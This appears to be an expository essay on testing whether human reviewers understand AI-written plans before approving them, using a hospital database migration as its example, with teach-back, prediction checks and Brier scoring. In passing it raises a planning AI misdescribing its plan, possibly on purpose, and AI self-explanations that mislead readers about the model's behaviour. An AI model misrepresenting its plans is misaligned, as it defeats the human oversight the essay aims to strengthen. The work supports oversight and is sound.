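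The examiner can find weak questions by trying them on three groups: people who have not read the plan, people who have skimmed it for five minutes, and people who know it well. The examiner should choose the last group by what its members have done, such as rehearsing the move, because choosing them by scores on the same questions would be circular. The table gives invented results for groups of 20 hospital staff.

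| Question | Right, not read | Right, skimmed | Right, know it well | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Should the hospital check the warnings before the erasure? | 19 | 20 | 20 | Drop |
| At which step does the old database become read-only? | 1 | 14 | 18 | Drop |
| What does the screen show if the move stops at step 25? | 3 | 5 | 17 | Keep |
| What should the hospital do if the move is late? | 6 | 8 | 9 | Rewrite |

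The question about step 18 separates people who opened the plan from those who didn't, so it would have looked excellent if the people who had skimmed the plan had been left out. It might still help catch a reviewer who has read nothing, but it does not test understanding. When people who know the plan well get a question wrong, as they did with the one about the late move, the wording may be ambiguous or the answer key may be wrong.

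A hospital will not find 60 people to test its questions by Friday evening, and a trial of that size makes sense only for questions that many hospitals will use, for instance if an AI system writes similar plans for all of them. For a single plan, the examiner could ask three pharmacists who have not read it and drop any question that at least one of them gets right. If each non-reader has a 50 per cent chance of answering a bad question correctly, this rule will drop it 87.5 per cent of the time (1 − 0.5³). If each has a 10 per cent chance of answering a good question correctly, the rule will also drop about 27 per cent of good questions (1 − 0.9³). The examiner should therefore draft more questions than the check needs, especially for the critical targets.

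### Where the answer key comes from

The examiner also needs an answer key, but an AI system that writes a 40-step plan may understand it better than anyone at the hospital. The key could come from that system, a second AI system, human experts or a dry run of the plan on a copy of the databases. No experiment seems to have compared these four sources of answer keys for plans, but we can work out how each could go wrong.

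The system that wrote the plan can produce an answer key in seconds and may draw on reasons that it left out of the text. But its key will contain the same mistakes as its plan. If the system missed the allergy gap, for example, its key would give "a warning appears on the screen" as the correct answer, and the examiner would fail a reviewer who had correctly worked out that no warning appears. If the system has misdescribed the plan, by accident or on purpose, the key will probably repeat the misdescription.

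A second AI system can answer the questions without seeing the first one's answer key, and the examiner can then investigate the questions on which the two disagree. Agreement is weaker evidence, particularly if both systems come from the same developer or were trained on similar data, because they may then make the same mistakes. The second system may also lack information about the hospital. If the plan does not mention that the warning program uses the old database, the system cannot learn this from reading the plan.

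Human experts can supply that kind of local knowledge. A pharmacist may know which database the program uses, and a ward nurse may know what people really do when a screen freezes. But experts are slower, and each may understand only part of the plan. They may also share a wrong assumption, for example that allergy warnings always follow the patient's record. They should write their answers separately before discussing them, so that the most senior person's guess does not become the answer key.

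A dry run depends least on anyone's understanding. The engineer stops the rehearsal at step 25, enters a penicillin allergy for a made-up patient, prescribes penicillin and checks whether a warning appears on the screen. The result could still be wrong if the rehearsal copy differs from the real system, for instance if its warning program reads the new database from the start. A rehearsal also covers only what somebody thinks to try, as the missing test in the Veterans Affairs move showed. It cannot show what the hospital should do when its goals conflict.

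Berdy used something close to a dry run for his quiz. He required the AI system to base every question on a line in the company's automated tests that states what the program should do in a given case. He did not want the system to invent answers, because a wrong one would teach him something false. He still found a few supposedly wrong options that were also correct, and the system could not write questions about behaviour that no test covered.

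For the hospital plan, the examiner should use a dry run to settle as many of the critical questions as possible. For the rest, they could compare an expert's key with one from a second AI system, and only then look at the planning system's key. If the keys disagree about a critical target, the hospital should withhold approval until someone finds out why, because the plan may have a fault. It should also withhold approval if the head of pharmacy gives a reasoned answer that contradicts the key. The examiner should check that answer before marking it wrong, since the reviewer may have found something everyone else missed.

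Questions about a research programme that will take months are harder to write, because nobody can rehearse the programme and the experts may be no better than the reviewer at predicting how it will turn out. The AI system could divide the programme into stages. The reviewer would then approve only the first stage, and its results would supply part of the answer key for the next.

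## Asking the reviewer to explain the plan back

Asking the head of pharmacy about a penicillin allergy reveals where to look for trouble. When asked to explain the whole plan instead, the reviewer has to decide what matters and may never mention the allergy warnings. The examiner can model this request on teach-back, in which patients explain a doctor's instructions in their own words.

### How clinicians do it

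*Utilizing the “teach-back” method to improve surgical informed consent and shared decision-making* (Seely, Higgs and Nigh, 2022) describes teach-back as a loop. The clinician gives the information, asks the patient to say what they understood, corrects mistakes in words that suit the patient, and asks again until the patient gives an adequate account.

Before first asking a patient to explain something back, the clinician makes a *framing statement*, such as "I want to make sure I explained correctly". This puts the burden on the clinician. Without it, patients may hide their confusion. According to *Tool: Teach-Back*, a guide from the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ), some patients say yes to "Do you understand?" because they are embarrassed to say no.

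The wording is easy to get wrong. *Perception Versus Reality* (Feinberg, Ogrodnick and colleagues, 2019) quotes one doctor asking, "Can you tell me again what I just told you?", which tests the patient's memory. After an hour's training, doctors in the same clinics first said that they had covered a lot, then asked the patient to summarise the plan. Two patients replied only that they were fine, which didn't show whether they understood it.

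### What teach-back does for understanding

The closest medical parallel to approving a plan is consent to surgery, but the evidence there is thinner than it first appears. Seely, Higgs and Nigh found three relevant studies. In one, patients awaiting spinal surgery took a 27-item true-or-false test, received corrections and then discussed the gaps with a nurse by telephone. They knew more than a control group at admission, at discharge and six months after the operation, but they had been given a quiz with feedback, not asked to explain. The other two studies share a single trial. One of them, Prochazka, Fink and colleagues' *Patient perceptions of surgical informed consent*, reanalysed the trial's data and found that patients liked being asked to explain back what they had been told.

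That leaves one trial of teach-back's effect on what surgical patients understand. In *Enhancement of Surgical Informed Consent by Addition of Repeat Back* (2010), Fink, Prochazka and colleagues randomised patients at seven US Veterans Health Administration centres who were giving consent through a computer program. When a patient in the intervention group was ready to sign, the program prompted the clinician to test the patient on the essentials and explain again where necessary. On a questionnaire of 23 to 26 items, these patients averaged 71.4 per cent and the control group 68.2 per cent (p = 0.03), a difference of less than one question.

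*The “teach-back” method improves surgical informed consent and shared decision-making* (Seely, Higgs and colleagues, 2022) found a larger gain in a role-play. Student doctors recited the same script about gallbladder removal to 34 volunteers, then invited half the volunteers to ask questions and took the other half through two rounds of teach-back. The teach-back group scored 8.35 out of 10 on a true-or-false quiz, against 7.38 for the others (p = 0.048), and its conversations lasted about two and a half minutes longer. Only five people, all in the teach-back group, knew that altered stools are common after the operation. But that group also heard the key points again, so repetition alone might explain the gain. The study also can't show whether teach-back changes anyone's decision, because the researchers had told all the volunteers to consent.

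The largest effect comes from a Dutch emergency department. In *The impact of teach-back on patient recall and understanding of discharge information*, Mahajan, Hogewoning and colleagues (2020) first followed 239 patients who went home after the usual talk with a doctor, and then 244 whose nurse added teach-back. A researcher asked each patient about their diagnosis, treatment, follow-up appointments and reasons to come back. The share of patients with a gap in at least one area was 49 per cent without teach-back and 11.9 per cent with it. Teach-back added an average of 1 minute 39 seconds to a discharge talk of about three minutes.

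The researchers did not randomise the patients, and the two groups came in different months. The teach-back patients had also just answered a nurse's questions on the same four subjects, so the 11.9 per cent partly reflects practice. The differences between subjects are still relevant to plans, because patients were worst at saying which symptoms should bring them back to hospital, and the equivalent in a plan is knowing what should make somebody stop. Among patients whose doctor had mentioned such symptoms, 41 per cent of the control group had a gap in this subject, compared with 8 per cent after teach-back.

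### What lasts, and what people do with it

When Mahajan and colleagues telephoned the patients two to four days later, 34.1 per cent of the teach-back group had a gap, against 53.1 per cent of the control group. The teach-back group had lost about half of its advantage. The hospital plan has almost the same interval, since the head of pharmacy approves it on Friday evening and the engineer may have to stop it early on Sunday. The examiner should therefore ask the engineer the stopping questions again at the start of the shift, rather than rely on Friday's answers.

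People may keep following a routine after forgetting the reason for it. *Use of the Teach-Back Method in Adults with Cardiovascular Disease* (Rosa, Nardin and colleagues, 2026) reviews 18 studies, including one that taught people to check their own pulse for signs of atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat. Straight after the lesson, 93 per cent could name at least one symptom. Three weeks later, 94.7 per cent were still checking their pulse every day, but only 44.7 per cent could name a symptom. Other studies in the review found better retention, and one group of heart-failure patients was still ahead on knowledge after 90 days.

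The evidence on outcomes is even weaker. In one of the heart-failure studies that Rosa and colleagues review, patients who answered teach-back questions correctly were not significantly less likely to return to hospital within 30 days (p = 0.775). Readmissions fell sharply in some programmes that combined teach-back with other changes to discharge, in one case from 27.0 to 10.2 per cent, but it is unclear how much of the fall was due to teach-back.

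*Teach-Back-Based Interventions for Parents and Caregivers in Pediatric Healthcare* (Şenol, Ozcelik and Avcı, 2026) reviews nine randomised trials with 1,299 participants. It reports moderate confidence that programmes including teach-back help parents give children the right dose of medicine, and low confidence that they improve parents' knowledge. The dosing programmes also supplied other help, such as pictures, demonstrations or a dosing syringe, so the effect of teach-back is hard to separate. One trial isolated teach-back by giving 85 caregivers the same visual lesson on how much toothpaste to use and adding teach-back for only one group. The amounts the two groups used did not differ significantly.

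Şenol and colleagues also summarise a 2026 meta-analysis by Vick and colleagues, which found that teach-back had no consistent effect on knowledge in randomised trials in adults. Rosa and colleagues describe gains in knowledge as among the most consistent findings, but only five of their 18 studies were randomised trials. A cautious reading is that teach-back helps people give a correct account soon afterwards, though how much it helps varies widely, and that its effect on what they later do is uncertain.

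These results matter less when teach-back is used to find misunderstandings. A nurse who hears a patient describe the wrong dose has found a mistake, whether or not the correction lasts.

### How seldom clinicians do it

Feinberg and colleagues asked 16 residents, doctors in specialist training, how often they used teach-back. The residents believed they used it about 60 per cent of the time, a rough figure because they chose between "never", "some", "many" and "all" visits. The researchers then recorded 80 of their appointments, with the residents' knowledge, and heard teach-back in two, or 2.5 per cent. After the hour's training, the residents used it in 41 of 78 appointments, though six of the 16 still did not use it. Seely, Higgs and Nigh cite a larger survey in which only 17 per cent of residents said they routinely asked patients to explain their discharge plans.

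Lack of time is one reason teach-back is rarely used. In *An evaluation of the process of informed consent*, O'Sullivan, Feeney and colleagues (2021) surveyed 115 staff who obtain consent for medical research, and 40 per cent named time as a barrier. More than half worried about whether participants had understood complex information. But lack of time alone shouldn't keep a procedure that adds two minutes out of 78 appointments in 80. *Learning Teach-Back in clinical practice* reports interviews with 18 health professionals and four managers, some of whom said the method felt unnatural and made them insecure.

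An examiner at the hospital would have more reason to feel awkward about asking for an explanation, because the head of pharmacy is a senior colleague and the engineers are waiting. A hospital that wants reviewers to explain plans before approving them should record the explanations, because its staff may sincerely say that reviewers give them when they hardly ever do.

### A procedure for plan approval

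The examiner first asks the reviewer, the head of pharmacy, to close the plan, because anyone can paraphrase an open text line by line. With the plan closed, the task also tests memory, so the examiner should ignore forgotten step numbers and give any figure the reviewer asks for.

The framing statement needs a change. The examiner can truthfully say that the plan may be unclear, because an AI system wrote it and nobody has checked whether it is clear. But calling the conversation anything other than a test would be misleading, since the approval depends on it. The examiner could say: "The plan may not be clear, and we can't start until we know that it is. Please tell me what will happen this weekend, what could go wrong and what you would do about it."

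The reviewer then explains the plan without interruption or prompting. Afterwards, the examiner asks two follow-up questions about each critical target, one about how something works and one about what the reviewer would do. The examiner asks both even if the reviewer has already explained the target well.

| Critical target | How it works | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| Allergy gap | How does the prescribing screen find out about allergies on Saturday night? | The move halts just after the wards switch and can't resume until morning. What do you tell the wards? |
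| Erasure | Why does the erasure come so late in the plan? | On Monday a ward finds wrong doses. How does the hospital recover? |
| Comparison | What kind of error could the comparison miss? | All 500 patients match. What else would you want to know before the erasure? |
| Stopping | Which results oblige the engineer to halt the move? | At three on Sunday morning the test warning fails to appear, and you are asleep. What happens next? |

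To score the explanation, the examiner can adapt the scale that Mahajan and colleagues used, which runs from 1 (no comprehension) through 2 (minimal) and 3 (partial) to 4 (complete). For a plan, a reviewer could score 2 for mentioning the subject, 3 for giving part of what the target requires, and 4 for giving all of it, including the cause and the consequence. Wrong statements score 1. The score sheet needs one column for the unprompted account and another for the score after the follow-up questions.

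The examiner should not average the scores, because a high average can hide gaps. The Dutch control group averaged 3.72 out of 4, yet almost half of those patients had at least one gap. A reasonable rule would require a 4 on every critical target after the follow-ups and a 3 on two of the other three targets. One short question is enough for each of those three.

Two examiners should score the recording separately before they compare notes. Their raw agreement can be misleadingly high because most answers pass. Suppose they judge 100 answers. They both pass 80, both fail 8 and disagree about 12, with each passing 86 in all. They agree 88 per cent of the time, but two people who each passed 86 per cent of answers at random would agree about 76 per cent of the time (0.86² + 0.14²). *Cohen's kappa*, a standard measure that corrects for this, divides the agreement beyond chance by the maximum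 possible agreement beyond chance. Here it is (0.88 − 0.76) / (1 − 0.76), or about 0.5, which is too low for a rule that can stop a weekend's work.

A single plan gives too few scores to calculate kappa, so the hospital would have to pool scores from many approvals. On Friday evening, if the examiners disagree about a critical target, they can ask the reviewer another question about it.

### A poor answer and a good one

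Suppose the head of pharmacy gives this account: "The system copies the prescriptions, converts the doses and makes the old database read-only. It switches the wards over, redirects the allergy warnings and tests them. Then it compares 500 patients as a safeguard and erases the old database once everything checks out. The hospital can stop it at any point."

The reviewer's explanation is a shortened copy of the plan. Everything in it is true and in the right order, so a tired examiner might well accept it. But the reviewer mentions the allergy warnings without noticing that they fail for a while, and mentions the erasure without saying what it rules out.

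A better account might go: "For a couple of hours on Saturday night, the wards will be on the new system while the allergy warnings still use the old one. If a nurse enters a new allergy then, the doctor won't be warned. If the move stalls at that point, I'd have the wards check allergies by hand. They're comparing five hundred people out of sixty thousand, so they could miss a mistake that affects a few dozen. Once they wipe the old system, we can't go back. The engineer has to stop if the test warning doesn't show up."

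| Critical target | Poor account, unprompted | Good account, unprompted |
|---|---|---|
| Allergy gap | 2 | 4 |
| Erasure | 2 | 4 |
| Comparison | 2 | 4 |
| Stopping | 2 | 3 |

The better account leaves out the dose conversion and most of the steps. It also covers the critical targets incompletely, because it doesn't say that a wrong dose in the comparison must halt the move too. A follow-up question can establish whether the reviewer knows that. The remark about a few dozen patients is sound. If a conversion error affected 60 of the 60,000 patients and the system chose the 500 at random, the comparison would miss all 60 about 61 per cent of the time (0.999⁵⁰⁰).

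The poor account doesn't prove that the reviewer has misunderstood anything, because some people summarise when asked to explain. The follow-up questions distinguish a summary from a misunderstanding. If the reviewer answers that the hospital would recover from wrong doses on Monday by returning to the old database, the erasure score falls to 1 and the approval has to wait.

### Where the medical comparison breaks down

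Clinicians use teach-back to teach as well as to test, and the AHRQ guide describes it as an advantage that explaining something back "solidifies the information". This complicates an examiner's job, because a reviewer who repeats a correction a minute after hearing it has shown only that they were listening.

In *Interactive Informed Consent*, Rowbotham, Astin and colleagues (2013) randomised people to read a consent form on paper or to use a tablet that added a video and a quiz with corrections, and tested them the next day. Patients who had used the tablet got 85 per cent right on questions repeated from the quiz, against 63 per cent for the paper group. On new questions the scores were 68 and 54 per cent. The tablet group had learned more in general, perhaps partly from the video, but its lead was larger on the questions it had already seen. After correcting a reviewer, the examiner should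 therefore test the same target with a new situation.

The clinical loop also never fails anyone, because it continues until the patient gets it right. An approval check with that rule would eventually pass every reviewer, including those who had only learned which phrases the examiner wanted. The hospital could instead allow one correction per critical target. A reviewer who then fails the new question would go back to the plan and try again later.

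Length is another difference. The Dutch nurses checked what patients had learned from a three-minute talk, and patients with more complicated problems remembered less. Checking a 40-step plan is therefore unlikely to take only another 99 seconds. Eight follow-up questions and an open account would probably take the head of pharmacy 20 to 30 minutes, which is still far less than the ninety-minute meeting of a full comprehension audit.

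Finally, a nurse who corrects a patient knows the right dose, but the hospital's examiner may know less about the plan than the reviewer does. A confident wrong correction would do more harm than no correction, so the examiner should correct the reviewer only on points that a dry run or another independent source has settled. On other points, the explanation is still useful because the examiner can record what the reviewer expects and ask someone to check it.

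### Oral examinations run by AI systems

Universities have a problem like the hospital's, because students can now hand in polished reports they don't understand. Oral examinations would reveal this, but *Scalable Conversational Assessment* (2026) identifies two limits that recur in studies of oral exams in computing courses: the examiners' hours grow with the number of students, and examiners need a script to be consistent.

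In *Scalable and Personalized Oral Assessments Using Voice AI*, Ipeirotis and Rizakos (2026) used an AI system to conduct oral examinations. Their students at New York University had submitted thoughtful project reports, but many could not explain a single decision in them when questioned in class. For the final examination, a voice system asked each student about their own project and then about a case from the course. It examined 36 students in autumn 2025, for an average of 22 minutes each, and 37 in spring 2026, for an average of 30 minutes each.

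Grading cost about $0.29 per student in the first group and $0.96 in the second, and a $99 monthly subscription covered the voice. At the full price for voice, a 30-minute examination would cost about $3.40. The researchers estimated that two human graders paid $25 an hour would cost about $750 for 36 students, or $21 per student. Writing a new examination took another four to eight hours. A hospital could reuse its script for similar plans but would have to write new questions for an unusual one.

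Three language models from different companies graded each transcript separately, then read one another's scores and reasons and revised their own. Ipeirotis and Rizakos measured agreement with *Krippendorff's alpha*, which corrects for chance, as kappa does. By convention, alpha should reach 0.80.

| | Autumn 2025 | Spring 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| All three models gave the same score, before revising | 29% | 49% |
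| All three models gave the same score, after revising | 74% | 86% |
| Alpha before revising | 0.52 | 0.65 |
| Alpha after revising | 0.86 | 0.90 |

The graders agreed well in the later figures, but by then they had read one another's scores and were no longer independent, so some of the agreement may come from deferring. The researchers think the models were responding to evidence, because the models cited passages from the transcripts when they changed a score. For a critical target in a plan, the scores before revision are the safer guide to how clear the answer was.

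Agreement also doesn't show that the grades were right. The instructor and a teaching assistant graded the 36 autumn examinations themselves, and the instructor's grades came closest to those of the most lenient model. After reading the stricter models' evidence, the instructor accepted most of their lower scores. Ipeirotis and Rizakos call this comparison informal and say a proper test would need experts to grade the examinations without seeing the models' scores.

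Several things went wrong that would matter more in an approval. In autumn, 31 per cent of the system's questioning turns contained more than one question. A program that detected these and made the system try again reduced the share to 11 per cent. The system also reworded questions when students asked it to repeat them, and interrupted students with "Are you there?" while they were thinking. When told to choose a case at random from a list of eight, it chose the same one in six of the first seven examinations, so later students could have guessed which case they would get. In spring the researchers used ordinary code to choose the case. A hospital should use ordinary code to choose its follow-up questions too, and fix their wording in advance.

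Of the students who answered a survey, 70 per cent in autumn and 66 per cent in spring agreed that the examination tested their actual understanding, but 83 per cent in autumn and 63 per cent in spring found it more stressful than a written one. One student described knowing the material but struggling to express it in English under pressure. The examiner should let a reviewer with the same difficulty write or draw the explanation, and should not give marks for fluency or length. The shortest autumn examination, at nine minutes, received the highest score, and the longest, at 41 minutes, received one of the lowest.

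No one seems to have tested teach-back or AI-run oral exams on people who approve AI plans. For the hospital plan, an AI examiner could ask the questions and produce a transcript at any hour of Friday night, sparing staff the awkwardness of testing a senior colleague. Two people should still score the four critical targets, because the New York graders were marking coursework against a teacher-written rubric, where a mistake lost a student only a few points.

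## Asking the reviewer to predict what the plan will do

In a *prediction check*, the examiner asks what the plan will do in a stated situation and compares the answer with what the plan actually does. Examiners have less room to disagree about the result than about whether an explanation was good enough. Suppose the head of pharmacy explains that the hospital plan "protects patients with allergies throughout the move". Examiners could disagree about whether that explanation is good enough. But if the head of pharmacy predicts that doctors will get a warning about a new allergy while the move is halted at step 25, a dry run can show within a minute whether the prediction is wrong.

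A reviewer who predicts what a plan will do has to commit to a specific answer, whereas a fluent speaker can explain the plan vaguely without meaning to. But a prediction check is easier to pass in other ways, because the question hints at where the trouble is and someone who knows nothing can guess about half of yes-or-no answers correctly. The examiner should therefore ask for predictions only after the reviewer has explained the plan.

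### Next steps, results and changed conditions

A reviewer can predict a plan's next step, its result, or what it will do if a condition changes. Predicting the next step is usually the least informative, because the reviewer can look it up. It tests understanding only where the plan leaves the AI system a choice, such as what to do if the comparison of records crashes halfway through. To test whether the reviewer can predict results, the tester could ask what the wards' screens will show on Sunday morning. For a changed condition, the tester could ask what they will show if the move halts at step 25.

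People can know a system's next step without knowing what goal it is pursuing. In *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification*, Towers, Du and colleagues (2025) trained AI agents to play the video game Ms. Pac-Man with one of four goals: eating dots, eating energy pills and ghosts, surviving, or losing a life quickly. They showed 100 people explanations of the agents' decisions and asked which goal each agent was pursuing. Guessing would be right 25 per cent of the time. People who read a description of the agent's next action were right 28.7 per cent of the time, and those who saw which parts of the screen had influenced that action were right 22.5 per cent of the time. Those who watched a video of what the agent had done in a similar situation were right 53.0 per cent of the time.

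Researchers who study AI explanations also separate ordinary predictions from predictions about changed conditions. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) defines *forward simulation* as predicting a model's output from an input and an explanation. In *counterfactual simulation*, a person sees an input, the output and an explanation, and predicts what the model will do when the input changes. The hospital should ask mostly about changed conditions, because the plan's text seldom answers such questions and the worst dangers arise when the weekend does not go to schedule.

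### Freezing a task to ask about it

The ship-simulator researchers took the idea of stopping the simulation to question students from the Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique (SAGAT), which Mica Endsley developed to measure situation awareness at all three levels. Experts first identify the goals of the task and write questions based on them. The experimenter then freezes the simulation, hides the displays, asks the questions and compares the answers with the true state of the simulation.

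The number of freezes and questions varies between studies. In *The effect of working memory training on situation awareness*, people in a flight simulator answered 38 questions over six freezes of up to five minutes each, turning to the right to write so that they could not see the displays. In *Do team and task performance improve after training situation awareness?*, intensive-care teams answered 13 questions in one simulated case, about five minutes after it began, and 26 questions over two freezes in another. *Situation Awareness Measurement in Remotely Controlled Cars* says that the questions should be relevant, clear and easy to mark right or wrong, and that the technique detects differences better when the freezes come at random times than when all the questions come at the end.

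The best evidence that SAGAT works is an analysis of 152 studies, cited in *Measuring Situation Awareness*, a review of earlier reviews. In each study, the researchers expected awareness to differ between conditions, for example because one group had more experience. SAGAT detected the expected difference in 85.5 per cent of all the studies and in 94 per cent of the 64 that used it as intended. Some of the others asked questions only at the end, froze the task only once or twice, or combined all the answers into a single score, as the flight-simulator experiment did.

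Those percentages may overstate how well the technique works, because researchers are less likely to publish studies that find no difference. The definition of proper use also included having enough participants, which makes any difference easier to detect. Even if a method can distinguish two groups, it doesn't establish what score one person needs to pass. *Antecedents and outcome of situation awareness* (2026), which combines 87 studies, finds only a moderate association between awareness and performance, so some people who know what is going on still do the task badly.

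The main objection to SAGAT is that stopping a task changes it. A pilot who has just reported the altitude will probably watch the altimeter more closely. Stopping may also be impossible outside a simulator, such as when driving in real traffic. In an alternative called the *Situation Present Assessment Method* (SPAM), the operator answers questions while continuing to work, though this still takes some of their attention.

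In the hospital, freezing the real move could do harm by prolonging the allergy gap, so the examiner can freeze the dry run instead. At an unannounced point, such as step 25, the examiner switches off the engineer's screen and asks which steps have finished, what doctors currently can't see, and what will go wrong first if the halt lasts until morning. During the real move, the examiner could ask one or two short questions while the system is copying records and the engineer has little to do.

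### Predicting an AI model's answers from its explanations

SAGAT tests what people know about a situation, while other research tests whether they can predict an AI model's outputs. Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, collected 2,166 predictions from 32 undergraduates who had taken a course in computer science or statistics. Some models classified film reviews as positive or negative, and others classified people by whether they earned more than $50,000 a year. The students predicted the outputs first without explanations and then with one of five kinds, so the researchers could attribute any improvement to the explanations.

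Without explanations, the students were right about 63 per cent of the time on film reviews and 71 per cent on incomes. Only two of Hase and Bansal's 20 comparisons showed a statistically significant improvement with explanations. LIME, a method that lists the features with the most influence on an output, raised accuracy on incomes by about 11 percentage points. A method that showed a similar past case raised accuracy on changed inputs by nearly 10 points. Chance would produce about one significant result in 20 comparisons, so even these gains are uncertain. The students' ratings of an explanation did not predict whether they answered correctly after reading it.

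Those explanations were mostly words, numbers and weights. Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, tested explanations in prose. They showed 28 people a yes-or-no question and GPT-4's answer, then asked them to predict how the model would answer a related question. Reading the model's explanation raised average confidence from 3.21 to 4.38 out of 5, but accuracy rose only from 61.4 to 63.4 per cent, which could be due to chance.

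Accuracy was lowest when the second question reversed an assumption behind the first, as in "If A is not B but C". People got 36 per cent of these right without an explanation and 40 per cent with one, both below the 50 per cent expected from guessing. Some wrote that the explanation did not mention the condition that had changed. Others switched from a right answer to a wrong one because of a persuasive detail. After reading an explanation that compared mail carriers with more dangerous jobs, one participant concluded that the model would call police work dangerous. The experiment was small and GPT-4 is now old, but reviewers face the same kind of question when they consider a halted move.

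Explanations can also make a system's weaknesses harder to see. In *The Illusion of Competence*, Sieker, Junker and colleagues (2024) had 160 people judge AI systems that answered questions about pictures. The people saw every picture in colour, but the systems sometimes received it in grey. Even then, the explanations could mention green trees or yellow cylinders. Explanations generally made the system seem more competent instead of revealing that it could not see colour.

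Larger experiments use AI models as the predictors. In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (Mayne, Kang and colleagues, 2026), five models predicted how 18 models, including some of the five, would answer 7,000 altered questions about subjects such as heart disease and moral dilemmas. The researchers measured how much of the possible improvement an explanation delivered:

(accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

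For example, if an explanation raises accuracy from 70 to 79 per cent, it has achieved 0.09 / 0.30, or 30 per cent, of the possible improvement. The 18 models' explanations of their own answers achieved between 11 and 37 per cent. Explanations written by models from other families helped slightly less, which is a reason to ask the planning system itself why it chose a step.

But between 5 and 15 per cent of the explanations were so misleading that all five predictors got the altered question wrong. GPT-5.2, for instance, chose to let a car continue towards four men rather than swerve into four women, and its explanation cited a preference for not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it swerved, so somebody who had understood the explanation would have made the wrong prediction.

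A reviewer may therefore predict wrongly because the plan misdescribes what the system will do or leaves out a fact the reviewer needs. *Do Models Explain Themselves?* (2023) gives the example of a model that states in its explanation that omnivores can use chopsticks. A person who knows that pigs are omnivores will predict that the model thinks pigs can use chopsticks. But if the model does not count pigs as omnivores, it will say they can't, without contradicting its explanation. When the head of pharmacy predicts wrongly, the examiner should ask how they reached their answer and check whether the plan gave them enough information.

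### An experiment on reviewing AI plans

These experiments concern a model's answers to separate questions. Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) studied people reviewing plans, which is much closer to the hospital's problem. Each of their 214 participants reviewed plans for five writing tasks, such as summarising a news article or tidying meeting minutes, along with a draft that followed each plan. Three of the plans contained a deliberate error: a wrong step, a missing step or irrelevant steps.

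Participants rated how ready the plan and draft were, answered any prompts for their group, then rated the plan and draft again and wrote feedback. One group of 45 picked a step and said what the AI system must have assumed. A group of 50 chose the most critical step and considered what would happen if it failed or changed. A group of 59 did both, and 60 people had no prompt. The researchers checked whether each person's feedback identified the error, or correctly found none.

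The group that examined assumptions accepted faulty work least often, and the "what if" group accepted it most often (p = 0.008 for the difference, after correction for multiple comparisons). But neither group differed significantly from the group with no prompt. The assumptions group changed their readiness ratings more often than the group with no prompt, though this difference was no longer significant in an analysis that accounted for differences between individuals.

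An appendix makes the main result harder to interpret. In its figures, which are adjusted for the task and for personal traits, the assumptions group has the lowest accuracy, at 33 per cent, compared with 58 per cent for "what if" and 52 per cent for no prompt. Ghosh and colleagues call this consistent with their main findings, but it is consistent only if the adjusted figures count wrong answers instead of right ones. They may, since the appendix also reverses which tasks people judged more accurately, but Ghosh and colleagues do not say so. For now, the experiment is weak evidence that asking about assumptions helps.

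The prompts did not significantly change the overall effort people reported. People who answered both prompts found them more mentally demanding than people who only examined assumptions did. They also rated the prompts more helpful than either single-prompt group did, but were not significantly better at spotting errors. In separate interviews with 12 people, six preferred the assumptions prompt and four preferred the "what if" prompt. Some found the "what if" prompt tiring or disruptive.

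The "what if" prompt that Ghosh and colleagues tested had no right or wrong answers. Participants chose a step themselves and imagined a consequence, without learning whether they were right. In a prediction check, the examiner chooses the situation and a dry run shows whether the prediction was right. Ghosh and colleagues did not test this kind of check, so their results are mainly a warning that inviting people to speculate about a plan may not help them find its faults.

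### Scoring how sure the reviewer was

A reviewer who is wrong will probably ask someone if they know they are guessing, but will sign if they are certain. It is hard to tell from the answer alone whether a reviewer was guessing or certain. In the Ms. Pac-Man experiment, people who had read a description of the next action and felt "very confident" were right only 20.8 per cent of the time. Those who felt very confident after watching the video did somewhat better than average.

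The examiner can therefore ask for a probability instead of a yes or no, and grade the answers with the *Brier score*, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950 for weather forecasts. The examiner counts each event as 1 if it happens and 0 if it doesn't, subtracts this from the stated probability, squares the difference, and averages the squares across all the predictions. A perfect score is 0, and somebody who always says 0.5 scores 0.25.

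Suppose the head of pharmacy gives probabilities for four scenarios, and the engineer then tries each one in a dry run.

| Scenario | Event | Stated probability | Did it happen? | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| During a halt at step 25, a doctor prescribes penicillin for a patient whose allergy is a year old | A warning appears | 0.9 | Yes | 0.01 |
| The system leaves one ward's doses in the old format and switches the wards | That ward's prescriptions are missing | 0.8 | Yes | 0.04 |
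| During a halt at step 25, a nurse records a new penicillin allergy and a doctor prescribes penicillin | A warning appears | 0.7 | No | 0.49 |
| At step 36, the hospital returns to the old database | Prescriptions recorded since the switch are missing | 0.9 | Yes | 0.01 |

The squared errors add up to 0.55, so the Brier score is 0.55 / 4 = 0.1375. Three of the four events happened, so someone who knew only this 75 per cent *base rate* and stated 0.75 every time would score (3 × 0.25² + 0.75²) / 4 = 0.1875. The head of pharmacy has done better than that, and so knows something about which events will happen.

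Reviewers get the best expected score by reporting the probability they actually believe. If a reviewer believes that an event has a 70 per cent chance, answering 0.7 gives an expected squared error of 0.21 (0.7 × 0.3² + 0.3 × 0.7²). Claiming certainty would raise it to 0.30, because the reviewer expects to be completely wrong 30 per cent of the time.

Almost all of the head of pharmacy's error comes from the third scenario, which tests the allergy gap, a critical target. They thought a warning was likely when none would appear, so they should not pass, however good their average is. The hospital could require reviewers to give a probability of at least 0.8 to what happens in every critical scenario. A reviewer who said 0.5 about the new allergy would also fail, but would at least know to check whether a warning appears.

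Four predictions are also too few for the average to mean much. If the third event had happened, the same probabilities would have scored 0.0375. The Brier score is more useful once the hospital has collected a reviewer's predictions over many plans and can check, for instance, whether events the reviewer called 90 per cent likely happened about nine times in ten.

### Choosing scenarios where the obvious guess fails

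Most steps in a competent plan work. If 95 of 100 scenarios turn out as the plan intends, someone who has never read it can be right 95 per cent of the time by always predicting success. If they gave success a probability of 0.95 each time, their Brier score would be 0.0475, much better than the head of pharmacy's 0.1375. Scores are therefore comparable only when reviewers have faced the same scenarios, and those scenarios must include some where the obvious guess is wrong.

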